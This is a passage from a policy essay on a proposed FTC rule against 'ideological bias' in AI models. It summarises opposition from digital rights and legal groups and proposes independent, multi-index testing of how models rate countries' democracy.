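The joint *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The three digital rights groups argue that there is no "unaltered" model to return to, because nobody can turn the raw product of training into a useful system without making choices about its behaviour. They think accuracy is a clear idea for a medical classifier, where the right answers are known, but not for a language model as a whole. They also object that the FTC singles out one side of a political debate, for instance by using "so-called 'equity'"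 as an example of a goal that distorts answers. They warn that a future Commission could use the same power against what models write about climate science or vaccines. *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), from the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, also opposes the proposal, arguing that the Constitution forbids the agency from acting as the "Federal Truth Commission".

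Country ratings are easier to test than a model's behaviour as a whole, though the groups are right that no model is free of its developer's choices. Once someone has chosen an index and a year, anyone can measure how far a model's scores differ from the index's scores. Deciding who chooses the index is harder, because every government has a stake in its own score.

The United States is a good example because its V-Dem score has fallen steeply since 2023. An administration that rejects that score might regard a model that agrees with V-Dem as ideologically distorted, and a more flattering model as accurate. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention country ratings, so this is a possible misuse, not a stated plan. But FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in the announcement that the final policy would advance one of President Trump's goals, which raises doubts about the agency's independence. Other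 governments have the same conflict of interest. India's government has dismissed RSF's method as opaque, and China's already restricts what Chinese developers' models may write about politics.

One way to limit the conflict is to let regulators enforce honesty about test results but not decide what the results should be. If a company advertised that its ratings were within 5 points of V-Dem's, the FTC could check that claim as it would any other advertising claim, without taking a position on how democratic the United States is. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF accept that the agency has authority over marketing claims.

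A group of universities and index producers in several countries could design the tests. The tests should use at least two indices, because V-Dem and Freedom House sometimes disagree and one organisation's outlook should not determine which models pass. Index producers have a conflict of interest, because a cheap model could replace their work. They could reduce it by letting outsiders run the tests and by publishing scores for individual questions. Governments, like anyone else, could report factual errors in the evidence about their countries, but they should have no vote on the standard or on their own ratings.
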